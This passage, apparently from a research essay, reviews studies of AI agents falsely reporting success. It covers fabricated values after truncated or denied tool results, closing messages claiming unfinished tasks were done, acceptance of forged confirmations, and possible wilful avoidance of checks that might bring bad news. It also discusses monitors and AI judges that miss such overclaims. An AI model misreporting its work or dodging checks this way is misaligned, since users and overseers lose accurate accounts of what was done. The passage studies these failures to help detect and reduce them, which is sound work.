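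Kraishan inferred what agents noticed from what they wrote. An AI judge, which wasn't told whether a fault had occurred, read the tool's result and the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. An agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it therefore counted as not noticing, so the 41% of wrong values that passed as normal could include some cases of concealment.

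Kraishan first tried a finer coding scheme that separated agents that showed no reaction from agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away. The judge and a human coder agreed too rarely (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the study merged the two categories. Some agents smoothed over an inconsistency when reporting to the user, but the data do not show how many did so knowingly.

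In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they had expected. Their detection rate for wrong values was 59.6% with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Sun and colleagues found the opposite with their warning, perhaps because their models had a single output to judge, while Kraishan's had a plan to carry out. The result fits missed evidence slightly better than concealment, because the instruction gave agents that had been keeping quiet about wrong values a chance to mention them. But it did not tell agents to report what they found, and only one family of models received it.

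The wrong values seldom affected the outcome of the task. Agents given a wrong value reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60% of the time, close to the 63% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. The fault changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so the harm was mostly in what the agent then told the user. A study has to grade that final message to connect missed faults with overclaims.

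### Changing only what the tool returns

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the final answers of four agents, which ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents attempted 30 tasks with real files, databases and a small local web server. The researchers planned one of nine kinds of fault in each of 2,100 runs, and gave every task a second route to the answer that avoided the faulty tool.

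The team classified each answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result), or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact). Across all faulted runs, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications.

Many of these agents overclaimed without inventing anything, so "fabrication" is a poor description of what they did. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The sum was right for the rows it had received, but the agent overclaimed by saying it had totalled the whole table.

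Truncated results like these produced the most fabrications, 38.3%, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused permission to read a file. But the two faults differ in more than visibility, since a refusal leaves the agent with nothing to report, and the two occurred on partly different tools and tasks. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the same call to the same tool failed every time, and only the returned content varied. It covered 27 tasks, with three runs per model for each kind of content.

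| What the faulty tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% | 61% |
| An empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% | 44% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 41% |

The fabrication rate was less than half as high after a denial as after partial data. The rate of honest failure barely changed, while the rate of correct answers rose. Agents that met a denial apparently looked for the data elsewhere and often found it, while agents with partial data saw no reason to look. Part of the drop in fabrication therefore came from having fewer failures to misreport. The last column corrects for this by showing the share of failures that agents misreported, which was 61% after partial data and 41% after a denial. The returned content did affect how agents reported failures, but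 by less than the raw fabrication rates suggest.

Agents fabricated only slightly more often after an empty result than after a denial. The empty result carried no error message, but it also gave them no figures to build an answer from. Partial data may be so misleading both because it lacks a warning and because it contains something that looks like an answer.

Kaynar and colleagues call the process *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. They contrast this with an agent that retries repeatedly, runs short of steps and then makes something up, and their data fit silent ingestion better. When a lasting fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call at least three times fabricated in only 7% of runs and failed honestly in 82%. When the fault returned damaged or partial data, agents repeated the call at most once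 in 91% of runs. The agents chose for themselves whether to retry, and an agent that retries has usually noticed that something is wrong, so these figures do not prove that retrying makes an agent honest.

### An instruction to be honest

Kaynar and colleagues got the most useful result for the dispute about motives by repeating the runs with one clause added to the prompt. The clause told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to fabricate a value they had not obtained from a tool.

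| Fault | Fabrication without the instruction | Fabrication with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Truncated data | 38% | 40% |

The instruction to report missing data reduced the other fabrications but not the ones caused by truncation. This suggests that agents usually hadn't noticed the truncation, since an agent that thinks it has all the data won't report any missing. If they had usually noticed and presented a partial total anyway to look successful, the instruction should have reduced these fabrications too.

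The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. The more than 300 runs with truncated data were enough to reveal a drop as steep as the one after permission errors, though a small improvement could have gone undetected.

Missed evidence explains these numbers with fewer assumptions than a motive does. Agents could instead be concealing what they expect to get away with. In that case, the instruction made them more honest about failures a user could easily discover, but they kept hiding the truncation. That would require them to recognise the truncation, judge the risk of exposure and disobey a direct instruction only when that risk is low.

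The wording of the instruction is a more serious problem. It banned values that the agent had not obtained from a tool, but a total of truncated rows does come from a tool. An agent that noticed the gap could therefore have reported the total without breaking that part of the instruction, though it would still have ignored the request to report unavailable data. A clearer test would have told agents to say whenever a result might be incomplete.

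### Why agents fabricate after a denial

Missed evidence cannot explain why agents fabricated after an explicit denial, because the refusal was in their record. These fabrications occurred in 16% of runs in the experiment that varied only the returned content. The honesty instruction also cut fabrication after permission errors by more than half, although the tools returned the same refusals. This suggests that agents were able to report the failure but often did not without the instruction.

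The model would predict this result if the instruction raised the threshold for giving a definite answer. The result does not explain why the threshold was low before. Training might have rewarded agents for producing an answer, which would make these errors motivated. The agents might also have assumed that the user would prefer an estimate to nothing.

Ability also seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated after 25% of partial results and never after a denial, which is the pattern we would expect if it fabricated because it missed evidence of the failure. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated after 37% of partial results and 33% of denials, so making the failure explicit hardly helped. It produced about half of all the fabrications after a denial and was the least capable of the four models, answering correctly in only 19% of the main faulted runs. It may have failed to understand the refusals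 or to act on them.

Some of the 16% may not involve ignoring the denial. The graders counted any wrong value that an agent stated as fact, so an agent that accepted the denial, found another source and made a mistake using it would be counted with an agent that made up a number.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the rate of correct answers stayed the same. They think reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. But fabrication rose after every kind of fault, including the explicit errors, so helping agents notice hidden problems cannot be the only benefit of reasoning.

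Kraishan, however, found that models built to reason at length noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, though they changed course more often. In Advani's customer-service data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview had the highest rate of false success. It wrote long passages of reasoning arguing that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Such passages could come from a motive, or from mistaken confidence that actions usually work.

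### When the user can see the outcome

In these experiments, the problem was in a tool's result. An agent can also lack evidence because it cannot check the outcome with its tools, so it depends on people to tell it what happened.

The customer-service tasks that Advani studied include both situations. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the company's data. In the telecom tasks, which *τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced, the simulated customer has a mock phone and can check its status bar or switch airplane mode on and off. The agent can look up the customer's account, but it has to ask the customer to do things on the phone and report back. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end, for example if mobile data is back.

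False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% (15 of 442) in telecom. In 79% of the telecom failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over to a person. This is surprising at first, because a telecom agent cannot look at the phone to check the outcome, whereas an airline agent can look up the reservation it just changed.

The customer can make up for this by saying that the phone still doesn't work, which raises d. An agent without any motive to mislead would then make fewer false claims. But the customer can also tell when a claim of success is false, so an agent that wanted to look successful would gain little by telling someone with a dead phone that it was fixed. Both explanations predict fewer false successes, and the telecom figure fits them equally well.

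The customer may also have affected the count. Advani classified each failure by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I'm unable to". If an agent announces that the phone is fixed, the customer objects, and the agent gives up and transfers the call, the run counts as an honest failure because the closing message is honest, even though the agent made a false claim earlier. In the airline tasks, nobody would have objected, so the false claim would have been the closing message.

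Advani makes no causal claim about the telecom result, because there was only one domain of this type and it had few false successes. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to give the agent the customer's information without giving the customer a chance to object, or the reverse.

The personal-app tasks raise the same difficulty. Agents recorded "success" for 94.5% of the Spotify tasks they failed and 65.2% of the Amazon tasks they failed. Advani suggests this is because Amazon tasks require concrete actions, such as placing an order, where failure is "harder to hide". Failure is also easier for the agent to see there, because a shop that rejects an order normally returns an error. The agents' calls fit this second explanation, since repeated attempts to place an order were among the best predictors that an agent would admit failure. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar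 link between repeated retries and honesty.

The best predictors of a false success were sequences in which the agent only looked up information, such as past payments or saved cards, and then declared the task complete. When the task required a change, these agents' own records contained no call that could have made it, so no tool had misled them. These cases resemble the file review in which the agent opened 11 of 80 files.

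### Designs that always record success

The program that surrounds the model can also produce one-sided reports by itself. The personal-app data covered four designs for this program, with models from the same four families. Two of the designs recorded "success" every time they recorded an outcome (1,503 and 1,099 times). The other two recorded "fail" 293 and 161 times.

Someone who studied only the first two designs would see many overclaims and no underclaims, because an agent that never reports failure cannot report one by mistake. This one-sided pattern would not show what the agent had noticed or that it had a motive, since a design might, for instance, fill in "success" by default whenever the model ends a task.

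These designs also left many runs without any entry, 837 in one and 1,241 in the other, because the agent stopped before completing the task. A failure could therefore appear as a missing entry instead of a recorded "fail". Advani excluded both designs, along with runs that had no entry, before calculating that agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of their failures. The exclusion makes that figure a better measure of self-assessment, but it also limits the figure to two other designs, so it doesn't describe agents in general.

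### Forged success messages

Some tools return a false confirmation rather than just leaving out an error. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, an email service and a stockbroker. Each agent attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once after the researchers had changed something that a competent user could work around. A program then compared the site's stored data with what the task required.

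Forged responses caused the most trouble. When the agent submitted a form, the site returned the standard success code, sometimes with a "Saved" message on the page, but stored nothing. Six agents that read the pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs with these forged responses. They did not cause all of these failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the forged confirmation and declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order status. It completed the same task on the normal site. The agent's behaviour was reasonable if confirmations can be assumed to be true. Nothing in its record contradicted its conclusion, but reopening the order would have revealed the problem.

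The agents already had instructions to verify that a task was complete before finishing, but these were evidently not enough, as with Kraishan's instruction to check each result. An agent that treats a confirmation as verification may think it has complied. An agent could also avoid checking because the answer might be unwelcome, but there is no sign of that in the run.

People handled the altered sites better than the agents did. On a set of 140 tasks, the changes lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points, while the six agents lost between 18 and 28 points on the full set. An attentive user could therefore find the necessary evidence, although people sometimes missed it too.

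In another run, the same model had to sell its worst-performing shares and use the proceeds to buy more of its best. Its first two orders returned errors, so it ordered through a different part of the site. The site accepted the orders with the status "pending" and did nothing further. The agent reported that it had "successfully sold" 92 shares. It had responded sensibly to the explicit errors but overlooked the "pending" status, which should have stopped it from claiming a completed sale.

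Yin and colleagues classify both runs as "belief failures", a category that covers 75% of the classified failures by these six agents. A run belongs to the category if the agent declared itself finished while a required change was missing, even if it did not claim success. The name goes beyond the evidence, because an agent that knew it had not finished would be classified the same way as one that believed it had.

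### What the agent saw and what its checker saw

The program that scored these runs could read the site's stored data, but the agent could read only the pages it opened. Most studies of false success have a similar gap, because researchers need to know the true outcome even when the agent does not. The gap becomes a problem when someone assumes the agent had the same information as the scoring program.

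He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, offer a way to avoid this. One of their faults blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool returns "status: success". The agent can discover the truth by reading the reservation again. The team compares two moments in each run: T_E, when enough evidence to refute the false result has entered the agent's record, and T_S, when the agent first uses the affected fact, for example by telling the customer that the flight has changed. There are three possibilities:

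- T_E comes before T_S, so the agent had the contrary evidence when it made the claim.
- T_E comes after T_S, so the agent received the evidence too late.
- The evidence never enters the record.

We can conclude that an agent made a claim in spite of contrary evidence only if the evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact. Across 1,191 runs with faults, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on the false result and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before that first use in 17 of these runs and only afterwards in 27. A reader who found the evidence in the transcript and concluded that the agent had ignored it would therefore have been wrong about most of the 44 runs.

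By this test, the two runs on the altered websites differ. In the first, the agent's record never included evidence that the shop had not registered the return. In the second, the word "pending" appeared in the record before the agent claimed a completed sale, so the agent overlooked, misunderstood or disregarded it.

A checker that sees only what the agent saw has the opposite weakness. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that flagged an agent's answer if its values did not appear in the output of the agent's tools or follow from it, and that also used a stronger model as a supervisor. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was truncated. A total computed from half the rows is consistent with tool output that contains only those rows. The supervising model helped little because it began work only after an error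 appeared, and the monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Advani similarly found that AI judges reading agents' transcripts were poor at spotting false successes.

In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents had to file a report and create an issue in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. A program called the executor recorded whether each operation had taken place, while the agent received a response that the experimenter might have altered.

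One fault returned a forged pass when the agent asked for a verification of its work, though no verification had occurred. In one set of 24 runs with this fault, GPT-4o mini produced the correct files and issue every time, but it met the full requirements, which included a genuine verification, only once. When the program instead gave the agent another turn, with a neutral message that did not mention the forgery, it met the full requirements in 23 runs. If an agent reports a verified result after a forged pass, the report is false according to the executor's records, even though the evidence available to the agent supports it well.

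In another fault, GitLab completed the operation but the response never reached the agent, so a success looked like a failure. This is a false alarm in the probability model, and it allows a test that silent failures don't. An agent that simply follows its record should sometimes report failure in these runs despite succeeding, and its errors should lean towards underclaiming if such faults are common enough. An agent with a strong drive to look successful should be much less likely to report failure. Gupta used the fault to study whether advice helps agents recover, and measured whether they completed the work, not how often they underclaimed.

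## Checks the agent did not run: missing evidence or wilful ignorance

In the fault-injection experiments, researchers decided what a tool would return, but in ordinary work an agent controls much of its own evidence. It chooses which files to open, which tests to run and whether to look at the results. So even if an agent could not have known about a failure from the evidence it had, that may be only because it did not look for more.

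The probability model can include this choice. Suppose a share d₀ of failures become apparent without any check, a check would reveal a share r of the rest, and the agent runs the check with probability c. The detection rate is then:

d = d₀ + (1 − d₀)cr

If d₀ = 0.1, r = 2/3 and c = 0.5, then d = 0.4, which gives the 180 overclaims from 300 failures in the earlier example. If the agent always ran the check, d would rise to 0.7 and overclaims would fall to 90.

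The number of overclaims also depends on which checks the agent skips. If it ran the check on only a fifth of its failures, d would be 0.22 and it would make 234 overclaims, even if it checked its successes more often to compensate. An agent that avoided bad news would produce this pattern, but so would one whose failures happened to be hard to check.

### Four reasons for a missing check

| Why the agent ran no check | Example | What would have led it to check |
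|---|---|---|
| No check was possible | The outcome is on a customer's phone, which the agent cannot see | Access to the outcome |
| A check was possible but costly | The tests take hours to run | A lower cost |
| The agent overlooked a cheap check | It could have reopened an order after a shop confirmed it | A reminder |
| The agent avoided a cheap check because it might bring bad news | It suspects that a program is broken and does not run it | Better odds of good news |

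Skipping a check is *wilful ignorance* only if the agent does it to avoid bad news. If the agent then reports success, its overclaim is a motivated error, even though its record contains no evidence of the failure. An agent that skips checks to save effort may be doing poor work, and training may have made it lazy, but saving effort is a different aim from looking successful.

All four cases look the same in the record, where a tool call is missing. Economists face the same difficulty when they study people. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call avoidance "active" only if a person knows that the information is available and either can get it for free or would avoid it even if it were free. This definition excludes people who overlook information or are put off only by its cost.

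Golman and colleagues add that cost makes avoidance hard to identify. Someone who declines an expensive medical test may want to save money, avoid learning the result, or both. The price can also serve as an excuse. An agent's explanation that it skipped a test to save time is similarly hard to interpret.

### When an agent's own tests repeat its mistake

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that coding agents could have caught most of their failures, even though they can usually test their work. The study collected 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python software. In 1,000 of the runs, four models attempted every task five times. The other 750 included an extra instruction before the agent's first edit.

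An agent "submitted" if it handed in a patch (a change to the code) and "resolved" the task if the patch passed the project's tests.

| Model | Submitted | Resolved | Tasks with a wrong patch in all five runs | Share of unresolved runs from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

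Mehta calls the repeated wrong patches "silent semantic failures". They are silent to someone who checks only whether an agent submits a patch, but the agent may have seen signs of trouble. Submitting a patch is also not quite a claim that it works, since an agent with doubts might still submit its best attempt.

According to Mehta, the agents failed repeatedly because they misread the task in the same way each time. In one task, astronomy software silently converted a certain kind of data when users added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude interpreted the task as adding a warning while keeping the conversion, and spent 30 to 50 steps per run doing so. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Neither model solved the task in any run.

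Mehta also found that GPT-5's five wrong patches for a task resembled each other much more than patches for different tasks did. This is weaker evidence of a shared misreading, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to involve similar code.

A test written by an agent that has misread the task can contain the same misreading. If the agent wrongly thinks it should add a warning, it will test whether the warning appears. The test will pass, giving the agent more reason to believe it succeeded. Such tests can catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, but not an intention that differs from the user's. In the model, r is therefore high for slips and close to zero for misreadings. If misreadings caused all of GPT-5's repeated failures, its own tests could reveal at most 32% of its failures, however often it ran them.

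One of Mehta's added instructions told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test before it edited the code. The agent's average number of steps rose from 10.5 to 17.2, but it still resolved 44% of its runs. It still submitted a patch in 97.6% of them, so the tests rarely led it to withhold one. The number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. Another instruction told GPT-5 and Claude to state their understanding of the bug first, but it barely changed either model's results, since a model can state a misreading without correcting it.

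*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents' tests can miss their mistakes. It analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on all 500 of the benchmark's tasks. Twelve tasks needed at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each would take less than an hour, yet no agent solved any of them. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes passed their own tests, but in ten of the twelve tasks they had misjudged where the problem lay or how far the fix should extend.

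In one of these tasks, a figure's resolution doubled each time a user saved and reloaded it. The correct fix was three lines that saved the original value. The agent instead edited four other files to stop the display code from doubling the value. Wilful ignorance poorly explains such failures, because the agents did look for problems and were reassured by their test results.

### How much agents check

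Across the 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests, tended to solve more tasks. That share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%, and its rank correlation with tasks solved was 0.50, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But one agent, built on the Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

The correlation doesn't prove that checking causes success, since stronger models may both check more and write better code. It also doesn't measure honesty. A check can help an agent fix a failure or admit one, but Mehtiyev and Assunção counted only solved tasks.

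Their data contain a hint about whether agents avoid checks that might bring bad news. For six agents, they compared the share of steps spent on validation in tasks that needed small changes and in tasks that needed large ones. The strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whatever the size of the change, and the weak ones 12% to 19%. An agent that avoided bad news would probably check less on tasks it expected to fail. One that weighed the effort of checking against the benefits would also adjust its checking to the task. Because the shares stayed steady, the checking looks more like a habit than either of these.

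This is only a hint, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its difficulty, as the twelve unsolved tasks show. The agents may also have been poor at predicting which tasks they would fail.

In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance on ten tasks and then gave agents the original bug report. Trying to reproduce the bug would have shown that there was nothing left to fix. Each of the four models still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. Fear of bad news can't explain this, because the check would have brought good news. The agents may have assumed that every bug report requires an edit, or training may have taught them that submitting no changes looks like failure.

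### Wilful ignorance in people

The best-known experiment on wilful ignorance comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant, the "dictator", chose between two options that paid money to the dictator and to an anonymous receiver. There were two possible sets of payments:

| | Conflicting interests: dictator / receiver | Shared interests: dictator / receiver |
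|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) summarises the results. When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the receiver would get four more. Other dictators knew only that the two sets of payments were equally likely, but could click a button for free to find out which applied. Of these, 44% did not click, and 86% of those who didn't chose A. Among the dictators who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25% chose A.

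Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. When they didn't know the receiver's payment, they could take the extra dollar without having to see themselves as selfish.

Dictators may also have innocent reasons not to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, point out that clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and that people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the receiver's payments and one that did not, so both choices took the same effort and time. Even so, 53% of dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of those chose A. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them receivers.

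*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) measured how much of the ignorance came from the motive, using six studies with 6,421 participants. In the standard game, 62% to 73% of participants did not look. In a control version, the dictator's payment went to a third person, so looking could not force anyone to choose between fairness and their own money. Even then, 41% to 56% did not look.

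The motive therefore accounted for only 14% to 34% of the failures to look, depending on the study. Attributing all of them to wilful ignorance would have overestimated its role roughly three- to sevenfold. In one study, Exley and Kessler made participants first decide whether to look, and the share who stayed ignorant fell from 65% to 21%. They suggest that laziness, inattention and confusion may explain many of the failures that the motive does not.

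People do sometimes avoid information wilfully, but counting every time someone didn't look greatly overstates how often they do. Counting the checks an agent didn't run could overstate its wilful ignorance in the same way.

### Whether models avoid bad news

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether language models look for evidence that might count against a plan. Each model played a professional in charge of launching an AI system, such as an assistant for a hospital emergency department. The model could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing.

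The prompts varied the chance of finding a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious it was likely to be, the cost of inspecting, and how they described the evidence. Each model answered each of the resulting 900 scenarios five times. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

When the chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, the inspection rate rose from 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5, from 60% to 81% for Sonnet and from 40% to 53% for o3. Opus inspected nearly every time at all three probability levels. The severity of the problem had a larger effect, with o3's inspection rate rising from 15% at the lowest level to 89% at the highest. A model that simply avoided bad news would have inspected less as problems became more likely or more serious.

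However, inspecting also becomes more useful when a problem is likely. Let q be the chance of a problem and h the chance that a problem would make the launch fail, and suppose the launch succeeds if there is no problem. Launching despite a problem then earns 100 − 250h points on average, so the model should cancel if h is above 0.4. In that case, inspecting is worth:

q(250h − 100)

Raising q from 10% to 70% makes the inspection seven times as valuable. This extra value may have outweighed some reluctance to hear bad news. Inspections rose by only 13 to 21 points for the three models with room to increase, which could be because the models were reluctant or just because they gave little weight to the stated probability.

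A second experiment, on 50 selected scenarios, separated the cost of inspecting from its consequences. These are the shares of runs in which each model inspected the evidence:

| Terms of the inspection | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with no duty to act on the findings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, but the model must fix any problem, which may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
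| Costs 60 points, with no duty to act | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

Cost had the largest effect, and skipping a costly inspection was often sensible. An inspection with a 10% chance of finding a problem would be worth only 15 points, even if that problem were certain to make the launch fail.

The clearest case of avoidance is the fall in o3's inspection rate from 100% to 40%. It meets both of Golman and colleagues' conditions, because the inspection was free and the model knew about it. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the mention of delay or cancellation, o3 inspected in 86% of runs, so the threat to the launch was the main deterrent.

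But the scoring could also reward the model for not checking. If it found a problem and had to cancel the launch, it would score nothing, while launching without checking would score 100 − 250h points, which is positive when h is below 0.4. So o3 may have been maximising the points in the prompt. It would still have been avoiding bad news, but that wouldn't show that training had given it a general drive to appear successful.

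Two of the other models, by contrast, inspected more often. With a 60-point deduction for inspecting already in place, adding the duty and the threat raised GPT-5.5's inspections from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that the duty may have made inspection seem like a required procedure.

When the models explained why they skipped the evidence, none described ignorance as useful. This is weak evidence against wilful ignorance, because their explanations often left out things that affected their choices. In a set of borderline cases, Tafveez replaced a description of vague background records with a description of a possible report, and 48% to 80% of the decisions changed, depending on the model. Only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the difference.

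The experiment also differs from an agent's usual situation. The prompt pointed out the evidence and stated the payoffs. The models had not built the systems they were launching, so they had no failure of their own to discover.

### The parts that agents skip

Greenblatt observes that agents tend to skip the parts of their own work that they are more likely to get wrong. This observation is part of the case that agents are apparent-success-seeking.

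An agent may innocently leave the hard parts of a task unchecked because they take more work to check. It can find out whether a program starts by running one command, but it may have to build a simulation to find out whether the program can handle a thousand simultaneous users. The agent may also leave the hard parts until last and run short of time.

If the agent is being wilfully ignorant, it skips the check because it suspects that the hard part doesn't work. If the check confirmed this, the agent would have to fix the failure or admit it, instead of just saying "done".

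Both explanations predict that agents will skip the same checks, because the difficult parts of a task are both harder to check and more likely to contain failures. Observing more agents at ordinary work would therefore not show which explanation is right.

The effort required also explains only why an agent skipped something, not why its report leaves out the gap, as Greenblatt found reports often did. As with the unopened files, the agent could tell from its own record what it had skipped, and it could have said so in one sentence.

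### A test for wilful ignorance

Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering an agent a check that always takes the same resources and is equally useful, and varying only how likely it is to reveal a failure. An agent that decides only by resources and usefulness should run the check equally often, while one that avoids bad news should run it less often when failure is more likely.

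Golman and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people. Participants took an IQ test or had others rate their attractiveness, then received partial results. Those whose partial results were worse than they expected were less likely to want the full results, and some paid not to see them.

Keeping the usefulness equal takes some care, because a check normally becomes more useful as failure becomes likelier. Researchers can offset this by making each missed failure less costly. Suppose an agent has finished a task and will report success unless a check reveals a failure:

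| Chance that the task failed | Points lost if the agent reports a failure as a success | Average points saved by a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 |

If the check deducts 2 points in both cases, the agent gains 4 points on average by running it. The cases differ only in the chance of bad news and the size of the loss.

The size of the loss could still distort the result. The models in Tafveez's study responded much more to how serious a problem was than to how likely it was. An agent with the same tendency would run the check less often in the 30% case because the loss is smaller, so it would seem to be avoiding bad news.

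A control like Exley and Kessler's would help. The agent would face the same two offers for another agent's work, where a failure would not reflect on it. Suppose it checks its own work 80% of the time when failure is unlikely and 60% when failure is likelier, and the other agent's work 80% and 72% of the time. The 8-point fall for the other agent's work suggests how much of the 20-point fall for its own work is due to the size of the loss. The remaining 12 points would be evidence of wilful ignorance.

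The researchers should supply the check themselves, such as a set of hidden tests that returns "pass" or "fail". If the agent wrote its own tests, they might reflect its misreading of the task and be less useful on the harder tasks. The agent should also have to accept or decline the check explicitly, so that the researchers can tell whether it overlooked the check or avoided it.

If the extra fall did not appear, it would become more likely that agents skip checks in ordinary work because the checks take time and effort or because the agents overlook them. A motive could still affect their reports later, if they ran a check, saw the failure and reported success anyway.

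## What the agent could have known: evidence present, noticed and usable

When an agent skips a check, its record may contain no sign of the failure. In other cases, the record contradicts the report. The file-review agent, for example, opened 11 of 80 files but claimed to have finished them all. Saying that this agent "could have known" better can mean several things, and each supports a different conclusion about motive.

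### Four senses of "could have known"

Suppose an agent has to total a company's orders. At its second step, a tool lists the tables in the database and shows that the orders table has 1,000 rows. At its twelfth step, the agent queries that table and gets 500 rows, with no warning that the rest are missing. It adds up the 500 and reports the result as the total for all orders.

| What "could have known" might mean | Does it hold here? |
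|---|---|
| The evidence is in the agent's record | Yes, because the record contains both the row count and the 500 rows |
| The model's internal states carry the information | Unknown until someone examines them |
| The agent's self-assessment can draw on the information | Unknown until someone compares how confident the agent is in totals from complete and truncated tables |
| The agent could infer the failure with effort | Yes, because it could count the rows with one line of code and compare the result with 1,000 |

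A model's *internal states* are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes text. They depend on the text in its context and on what it learned in training, but they don't necessarily represent everything the text implies. The model might not compare the row count from step 2 with the rows from step 12, and if it doesn't, its internal states may not represent the mismatch at all.

If the tool had listed the tables without their sizes, the record would contain no direct evidence of the truncation. An agent might still suspect it if it knew that software often cuts off results at a round number such as 500. How much an agent can infer therefore depends on its background knowledge as well as its record.

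Anyone who judges an agent's report has to decide how much effort to expect from the agent. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, used an AI judge with a rubric for "overselling". An agent oversold its work only if the accurate information was available in its own tool outputs, logs or reasoning, and if it could have reported accurately without special insight. The truncated table is a borderline case under this test because counting the rows is trivial, but thinking to count them may take special insight.

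A model's internal states can also contain information that the agent cannot report about itself. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses agents that keep a conclusion while judging it unjustified. The paper distinguishes the information a system contains, the information that shapes which conclusions it keeps, and the information its self-assessment can use.

Agolli cites an experiment in which Orgad and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to separate the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. For one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The internal states therefore contained information about errors that the model's own judgments did not reflect.

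Models may act on such information too. Agolli cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the probabilities a model gave to the words of its answer predicted whether it would abandon that answer when given contrary advice. But models seem to have limited insight into their own states. When Lindsey planted concepts in the internal states of several models, even the most capable detected them in only about 20% of trials. Agolli concludes that an agent could use information about its mistakes that is unavailable to its self-assessment, but concedes that no study has yet shown this in a current system.

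An agent might sincerely report success even though a probe could find the failure in its internal states. Such agents, if they exist, complicate both explanations of overclaiming. If information about the failure also influenced what the agent left out of its report, the error could be motivated without being conscious, as in Greenblatt's account of "subconscious" drives.

The probability model can represent some of these distinctions. Let *e* be the probability that evidence of a failure enters the record, *n* the probability that the agent notices it there, and *s* the probability that the agent then admits the failure. The detection rate d is e × n. If the agent never reports failure for any other reason, the share of its failures that it reports as successes is:

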